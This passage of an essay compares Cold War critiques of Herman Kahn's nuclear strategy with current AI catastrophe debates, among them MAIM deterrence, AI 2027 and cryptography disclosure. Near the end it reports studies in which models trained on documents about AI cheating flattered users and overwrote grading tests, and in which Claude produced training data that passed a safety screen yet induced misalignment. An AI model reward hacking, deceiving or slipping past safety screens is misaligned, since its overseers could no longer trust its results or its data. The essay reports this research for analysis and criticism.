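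In a real war, everything would happen at once. Fallout would keep repair crews away from the railways, and without railways the surviving farms couldn't feed the surviving towns. Green says Kahn's economic analysis has the same weakness, because it treats an economy as separate parts, some of which could be destroyed without seriously affecting the rest. A factory a hundred miles from the nearest explosion would still have to close if its only supplier of ball bearings, in Cleveland, had been destroyed. The recovery times in Kahn's table depend on how often this would happen, which he hadn't studied.

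Green also objects that Kahn gives no reason to believe any of his scenarios is likely, yet argues that the country must prepare for everything because anything can happen in war. Pinkerton makes a similar complaint about Kahn's speculation on the nuclear peril from "Soviet juvenile delinquent Eskimos". By Pinkerton's account, Kahn joked that civil defence came in a "Cheap Starter Set" for $200 million and a "Luxurious" version for $20 billion, but an official couldn't tell from the scenarios which one to buy.

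Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who had written on the limits of game theory, raised the difficulty in a more general form in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). To calculate the best course of action, a strategist needs a probability and a value for each outcome. For nuclear war, the strategist has no record from which to estimate the probabilities, and the values are his own or his employer's.

Shuttleworth, in New Left Review, accepted Kahn's claim that civil defence could limit the damage of a nuclear war, and said the only problem was one of degree. Shuttleworth joked that a nuclear war on earth would have a very low casualty rate if everyone moved to the moon. The point is fair, because Kahn showed that some amount of preparation would save a great many people, but he also needed to show that a country could afford that amount and get it built and working in time.

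### Whether a nuclear war could stop partway

Kahn's limited wars require two governments to stop fighting before using everything they have. The economist Thomas Schelling had some experimental support for the idea that opponents can find a stopping point without negotiating. He asked pairs of people to divide $100 into two piles without communicating. If their divisions matched, they kept those shares, and if not, they got nothing. Most pairs chose an even split. Schelling suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might settle on similarly obvious limits, such as the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them.

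Green replied that Schelling's players shared a culture, had very little at stake and weren't enemies. Morton Deutsch produced something like real hostility among volunteers in similar experiments, and his tentative conclusions were the opposite of Schelling's. In Schelling's favour, the line he picked has held in every war since 1945, but no one knows whether governments could find another line after crossing it.

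Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, calls the Cold War literature on escalation "deeply flawed" because it relied heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once someone had used a nuclear weapon. Kahn's example of the asylum doesn't answer this. A limited war stays limited only if leaders on both sides behave sensibly while nuclear weapons are exploding in their countries, and an analyst can't ensure that by planning for irrational behaviour.

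### Were such attacks rare?

Kahn was roughly right when he wrote that attacks on analysts' competence were rare. Miller had questioned how far technical study could go, and The Harvard Crimson had taken the strategy seriously in February 1961, praising Kahn for his precision. But Dissent's first notice of *On Thermonuclear War*, *And Where Will I Get A Malted?*, opens with a comic story about a man who slept through seven big fires. The criticism of his methods that Kahn had asked for soon followed. Green's essay cites an article from April 1963, so it came later, and Rapoport's book appeared in 1964. Green returned to the subject in his book *Deadly Logic* (1968).

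Kahn was also right about game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He told Miller that he had made no formal use of it, and Green, who thought Kahn relied on it only informally, aimed most of his criticism of game theory at other writers. Green's objections to the survival estimates don't depend on game theory.

### Politics behind the expertise

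Marcus Raskin, who had worked on disarmament for the National Security Council staff, attacked the strategists as a group in "The Megadeath Intellectuals", published in November 1963. Kahn's former RAND colleague Albert Wohlstetter replied in The New York Review of Books a month later. As Wohlstetter quotes him, Raskin attributed most of the arms debate to a desire for "rewards in money and power and prestige" and said that the debate "cannot be read for its content". Raskin also repeated a suggestion that strategists had devised theories of restrained warfare to help the military justify more spending.

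Albert Wohlstetter's reply is convincing on both points. He says that even a devil might state a truth, and that several scientists whom Raskin approved of had also taken defence money. The theories of restraint dated from the years of massive retaliation, when officials opposed them, which suggests that the strategists were not trying to please their employers.

Green's version of the complaint is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He says that analysts chose their political assumptions first and then presented the conclusions as findings, which made anyone who opposed nuclear deterrence look biased or ignorant. He cites Albert Wohlstetter, who had criticised the scientists of the Pugwash disarmament conferences because none of them, to his knowledge, had done an "empirical study of military operations likely in a nuclear war". Green replied that the strategists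 hadn't either, since there was no such war to study, and that using a computer didn't make Kahn's work any more empirical than Bertrand Russell's opinions.

Green adds that Kahn gave civil defence careful attention but treated disarmament with contempt. The charge of contempt is too harsh, given the arms control proposals in Kahn's first book. But most arms control leaves the two arsenals in place and makes them less likely to be used. Green wanted a comparison with a world that had eliminated them, and Kahn never examined that alternative in as much detail as he examined shelters.

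This objection matters for Kahn's case for public debate. He said laymen must decide when experts disagree, but they can't do so if they mistake an expert's political assumptions for his technical results.

### Whether hope of survival makes leaders bolder

Kahn wanted shelters because a President who believes his country would survive a war can make threats that Moscow will take seriously. But the same belief may lead a President to make more threats. Kahn understood this. In *On Escalation*, he compares crises to the game of chicken. He warns that the danger of war may eventually "look less real than the tangible gains" and that governments may learn only after peace has failed that they couldn't all stand firm.

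Green thought the American effort to acquire a clear first-strike capability showed where such thinking led. In his view, the effort might seem sensible while the Soviet Union couldn't match it, but the next logical Soviet step was a new weapon that would threaten America's retaliatory force, overwhelm any civil defence plan and leave both countries less safe than before. The United States never built the shelter network Kahn wanted, so nobody found out whether it would have made Soviet leaders more careful or American leaders more reckless. One can accept Kahn's whole defence of thinking about nuclear war and still expect the shelters to do more harm than good.

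### Nuclear winter

Kahn's survival estimates left out the cooling that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could cause, which scientists worked out only after he had published them. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan reported in Science that in many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25 °C. Turco called this nuclear winter. More detailed climate models soon gave milder cooling, but even a much smaller drop in temperature can ruin harvests. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in Nature Food that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine.

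Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how much of it would rise high enough to stay up for years. A Los Alamos team under Jon Reisner calculated in 2018 that a regional war would send up too little soot to cause a nuclear winter. If Xia and colleagues are even roughly right, though, the 160 million dead in the bottom row of Kahn's table is far below the worst case. His plan to sort food into five grades by radioactivity assumes that food would be available. Shelters wouldn't help much against several years without proper harvests, and most of the deaths would occur in countries that had taken no part in the war.

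Kahn could hardly have foreseen nuclear winter in 1960. But he knew he hadn't studied how the effects of a war would combine, so he could have been less definite in saying that most survivors would lead normal and happy lives. The science supports his broader claims better. The amount of smoke depends heavily on how many cities burn, so some nuclear wars would still be far worse than others. And people learned about nuclear winter because scientists studied nuclear war in detail and published what they found. Their results made such a war look worse, which counts against the claim that detailed study always makes it easier to accept.

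### Ghamari-Tabrizi and Levin

Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, who published *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* in 2005, faults both sides. She thinks Kahn's fiercest critics slandered him, and compares their anger to the campaigns against comic books for supposedly corrupting the young. She also argues that Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* borrows Kahn's manner more than it satirises him. Kahn liked the film and jokingly asked Kubrick for a royalty.

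She still judges Kahn severely. She admires his intellectual courage, but says it was "folly to downplay the scientific uncertainties" in his predictions of survival, and worse than folly to dismiss the morality of fighting with weapons that would kill millions of innocent people. Levin, reviewing her book in the Washington Examiner, calls this unfair. Kahn wrote openly of "chilling uncertainties" and of the gaps in his own analysis, and said that no policymaker could comfortably go to war based on his speculations. His overriding aim was to make war less likely and to limit the deaths if one came.

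Levin and Green each have a point about uncertainty. Levin is right that Kahn included caveats, and Green could hardly have made his case without them. But Kahn also asked whether the survivors would envy the dead and answered no, and many more people remember that answer than remember his doubts about how the effects of a nuclear war would combine.

Levin's defence is weaker on morality. He says that if there was a moral side, Kahn felt that he was on it. That describes Kahn's intentions, but it doesn't establish that a government may threaten to kill millions of civilians, or carry out the threat if it fails. Some years after the exchange with Miller, *Churches and the Bomb*, an editorial in Worldview, observed that Kahn had changed some of his opinions, including his view of how responsibly governments would behave under the nuclear threat. The editors added that, for many people, the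 technical and political changes of the past ten years might not affect the central issue. Someone who believes that killing civilians on that scale is wrong whatever it achieves will not change his mind because a better shelter programme reduces the number of deaths.

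## The same dispute over AI catastrophe

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took up Kahn's phrase in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They write that planning for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, requires "thinking about the unthinkable". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

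"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) takes from Kahn the view that a government should work through a possible catastrophe in advance, including what its rivals would do. It argues that the United States should keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, keep up with its competitors, and deter any country from racing to superintelligence alone. It calls the deterrent "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project by secretly spoiling the training of its models or attacking its data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

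Kahn usually asked whether a government would carry out its threats. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, thinks neither the United States nor China would carry out a threat to attack the other's AI projects. He says neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could also block it. Covert sabotage might need fewer targets, but the attacker would still have to know when to act. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold for that, and he fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

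AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same point about knowing when to act. Iskander Rehman gives a historical comparison in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still didn't believe the test had happened. Rehman expects no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence.

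Mazarr would prefer that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and harden its own to survive an attack. He doesn't mention Kahn, but this is close to Kahn's remedy, which was to protect forces so well that a government could wait before using them. Mazarr objects to MAIM as a strategy but not to studying the subject, and he calls the debate over it necessary.

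### Scenarios of an AI catastrophe

Others use methods like Kahn's, though they may not have got them from him. RAND runs crisis exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which players acted as a committee of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response. Kahn's imaginary explosion near Mobile, Alabama, put players in much the same position.

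The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the story, an American company builds an AI in March 2027 that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. Copies of it speed up AI research fivefold. Better systems follow every few months, and by April 2028 research is going 2,000 times faster than with humans alone. The United States and China race each other, and the story splits into two endings when American leaders learn that their leading system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. In one, they press on and the AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control, though power ends up with the few people who own or direct the AI.

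One advantage of being this specific is that it gives people a definite number to dispute, which is how Kahn had defended his casualty figures. In Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, the reviewer agrees that capable coding systems are coming soon but disputes the fivefold speed-up. He argues that AI companies have more ideas than computing power to test them, so extra programmers would mostly wait for experiments to finish. His own estimate ranges from 20 per cent faster to three times faster.

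Kahn said that scenarios shouldn't be used to prove anything, whereas *AI 2027* presents its scenario as a forecast, which readers can check. In February 2026 its team graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. They had expected AI systems to score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by the middle of 2025, and the best systems that summer scored about 75 per cent. Most of their descriptions of what AI would be like were more accurate. That is a respectable record for a forecast of this kind, but it is little evidence for or against the most important claims, which concern March 2027 and after.

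AI Futures Project now also uses scenarios to test policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes things go well. In the *AI 2027* story, for example, the company must choose between running a system it doesn't trust and losing its lead to China. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause would hardly affect that choice, even with the threat of a lawsuit. The group also used the method to find a mistake in its own work. It had written a pause agreed between the United States and China, then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist, so it added a crash programme to develop it. The group treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid.

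In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, uses scenarios to compare dangers. They include misuse by terrorists, loss of control to AI, seizure of power by a few people, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries. Restricting the best models to the government and trusted companies may help against terrorists, but it makes it easier for a small group to take over. Kahn found a similar conflict between guarding against surprise attack and guarding against accidental war.

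If things do go badly, Barak expects a "hot mess" with no single cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, a moderately serious terrorist attack frightens Washington into restricting new models, and American and Chinese research moves into secret programmes. Each country fears the other until one thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. He considers the takeover in *AI 2027* less likely, partly because today's models tend to fail in ways related to their assigned task rather than secretly pursue an unrelated goal. He can't rule out such a takeover, but thinks there should be warning signs.

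### Whether a vivid story passes for evidence

Kahn's critics complained that he gave no reason to think his scenarios likely, and critics of *AI 2027* make the same complaint. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus calls *AI 2027* "undeniably vivid" and compares parts of it to a thriller. He notes that Vice President JD Vance claims to have read it. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 calls such documents "bad fan fiction" and describes the polished website as a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers.

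The story in AI 2027 does hide a great deal of uncertainty. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, estimated how long AI would take to get past several remaining obstacles. According to Inference Magazine, his 80 per cent range was two weeks to 18 months for one obstacle and one month to four years for another, but a story has to pick one date. Kokotajlo told a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that the authors had always given a spread of probabilities. He said his own middle estimate for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's, as he recalled, was 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that 2027 had become the group's claim to fame. He had a point, since the year is in the title and the probabilities are in the supplements.

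The AI Futures Project admits most of this. It warns that writing a detailed story can make the author overconfident, and that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. Its remedy is to write several scenarios with different starting points. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) partly supports this, finding that planners are more likely to fix on an early estimate when they work from a single scenario. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by GO-Science in June 2026, describes five contrasting futures. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes.

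Another approach is to analyze the risk without telling a story. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines how AI could contribute to extinction and why safeguards might fail, without giving a probability. This avoids false precision, but like Kahn's scenarios, it doesn't help an official set priorities.

### Whether the warnings encourage a race

Inference Magazine quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that *AI 2027* was "trying to make scary outcomes seem unavoidable" and so made them more likely. The reviewer also thinks that talk of an arms race raises the danger. He recalls that after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war, or even start one, before the Soviet Union could build a bomb.

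Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who warned of AI doom have already sped up the technology. Some evidence comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known of these people, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been trying to provoke a critic, but he was in a position to know how OpenAI began. Newman, who feared that Kahn's book would make nuclear war more likely, had no such testimony.

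The usual reply is that the race is happening anyway. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that the major AI companies expect to have superintelligence soon, which threatens the power of everyone not building it, so governments need a realistic plan. Kahn made the same reply about nuclear crises. Its weakness in both cases is the assumption that warnings don't affect how hard people race. For AI, the reply is more convincing now than it would have been in 2010, when few people were trying to build AGI and a warning could still introduce an investor to the idea.

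Nuclear history can also support caution over racing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on Cold War stability to argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects only to a crude version of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. It warns that treating AI as a sudden nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the arms race. Kahn spent much of his first book attacking that kind of thinking.

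### Stories about hostile AI as training data

Kahn once worried that if he described the Doomsday Machine, "some colonel" might order one. Unlike writing about nuclear war, writing about AI catastrophe might also influence the technology directly. Companies train AI models on huge amounts of text from the internet, including stories and essays about AI turning on people, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave.

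Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this directly in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by cheating on a task. They wrote two sets of artificial documents, one saying that Anthropic's model Claude tends to do this and the other saying that it doesn't. Neither set contained examples of the cheating. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tried to overwrite the test that was grading their code. The later training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe removed the worst of this behaviour, but some milder effects remained.

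In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying the amount of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI in the training data. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

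These experiments show that writing about AI can change how an AI behaves, whereas Kahn's writing about nuclear war could not directly change the weapons. They don't show that *AI 2027* or any other published scenario has made a model more dangerous, because the researchers added large amounts of artificial text to fairly small models, and one essay is a tiny part of a leading model's training data.

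The results also suggest a remedy that lets people keep writing and reading such texts. A company can leave them out of its training data or add better ones. But filtering has limits. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Unlike ordinary novelists and forecasters, Claude was trying to get past the screen.

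### Disclosing a weakness without the method

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Kahn accepted that, because of this risk, some details of weapons must stay secret. AI companies now face the same problem with what their models discover.

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. Publication let outsiders check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that with an attack like the one on HAWK, the researchers can release the code so that anyone can confirm that it recovers the secret keys.

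In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They did say that the weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

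This was a sensible place to draw the line. People defending a computer system need to know that they should switch and what to switch to. Only an attacker needs to know how the attack works. Attackers do learn from the statement that there is something to find, but the companies argue that others would make similar discoveries anyway, and silence would have left defenders with less time.

The secrecy still meant that outsiders couldn't test the claim as they had in July and had to rely on officials. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). American officials were less clear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National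 Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" the same day it joined two other agencies in saying there was no immediate and widespread one. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Bitcoin owners couldn't even learn from the statement whether the flaws affected the mathematics that protects their money.

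The Rupture Brief also objects that only two AI companies and the officials they consult now know which parts of the internet's cryptography are weak. Kahn was reassured that open sources came reasonably close to the classified figures, but the public has no comparable figures to use in arguing about these weaknesses.

### What outside evaluators may publish

A company's reasons for secrecy are harder to judge when the information concerns the safety of its own models. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns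 or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

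Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know, and outsiders can't weigh the breach against the value of the disclosure without seeing what was shared.

Within weeks, two companies set out formal terms for outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for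 a delay in publication.

These terms are much better than leaving a company to report on itself. An evaluator who finds something alarming can publish the conclusion even if the company removes a detail. But the company still decides what counts as confidential, and readers can't tell whether a redacted passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company.
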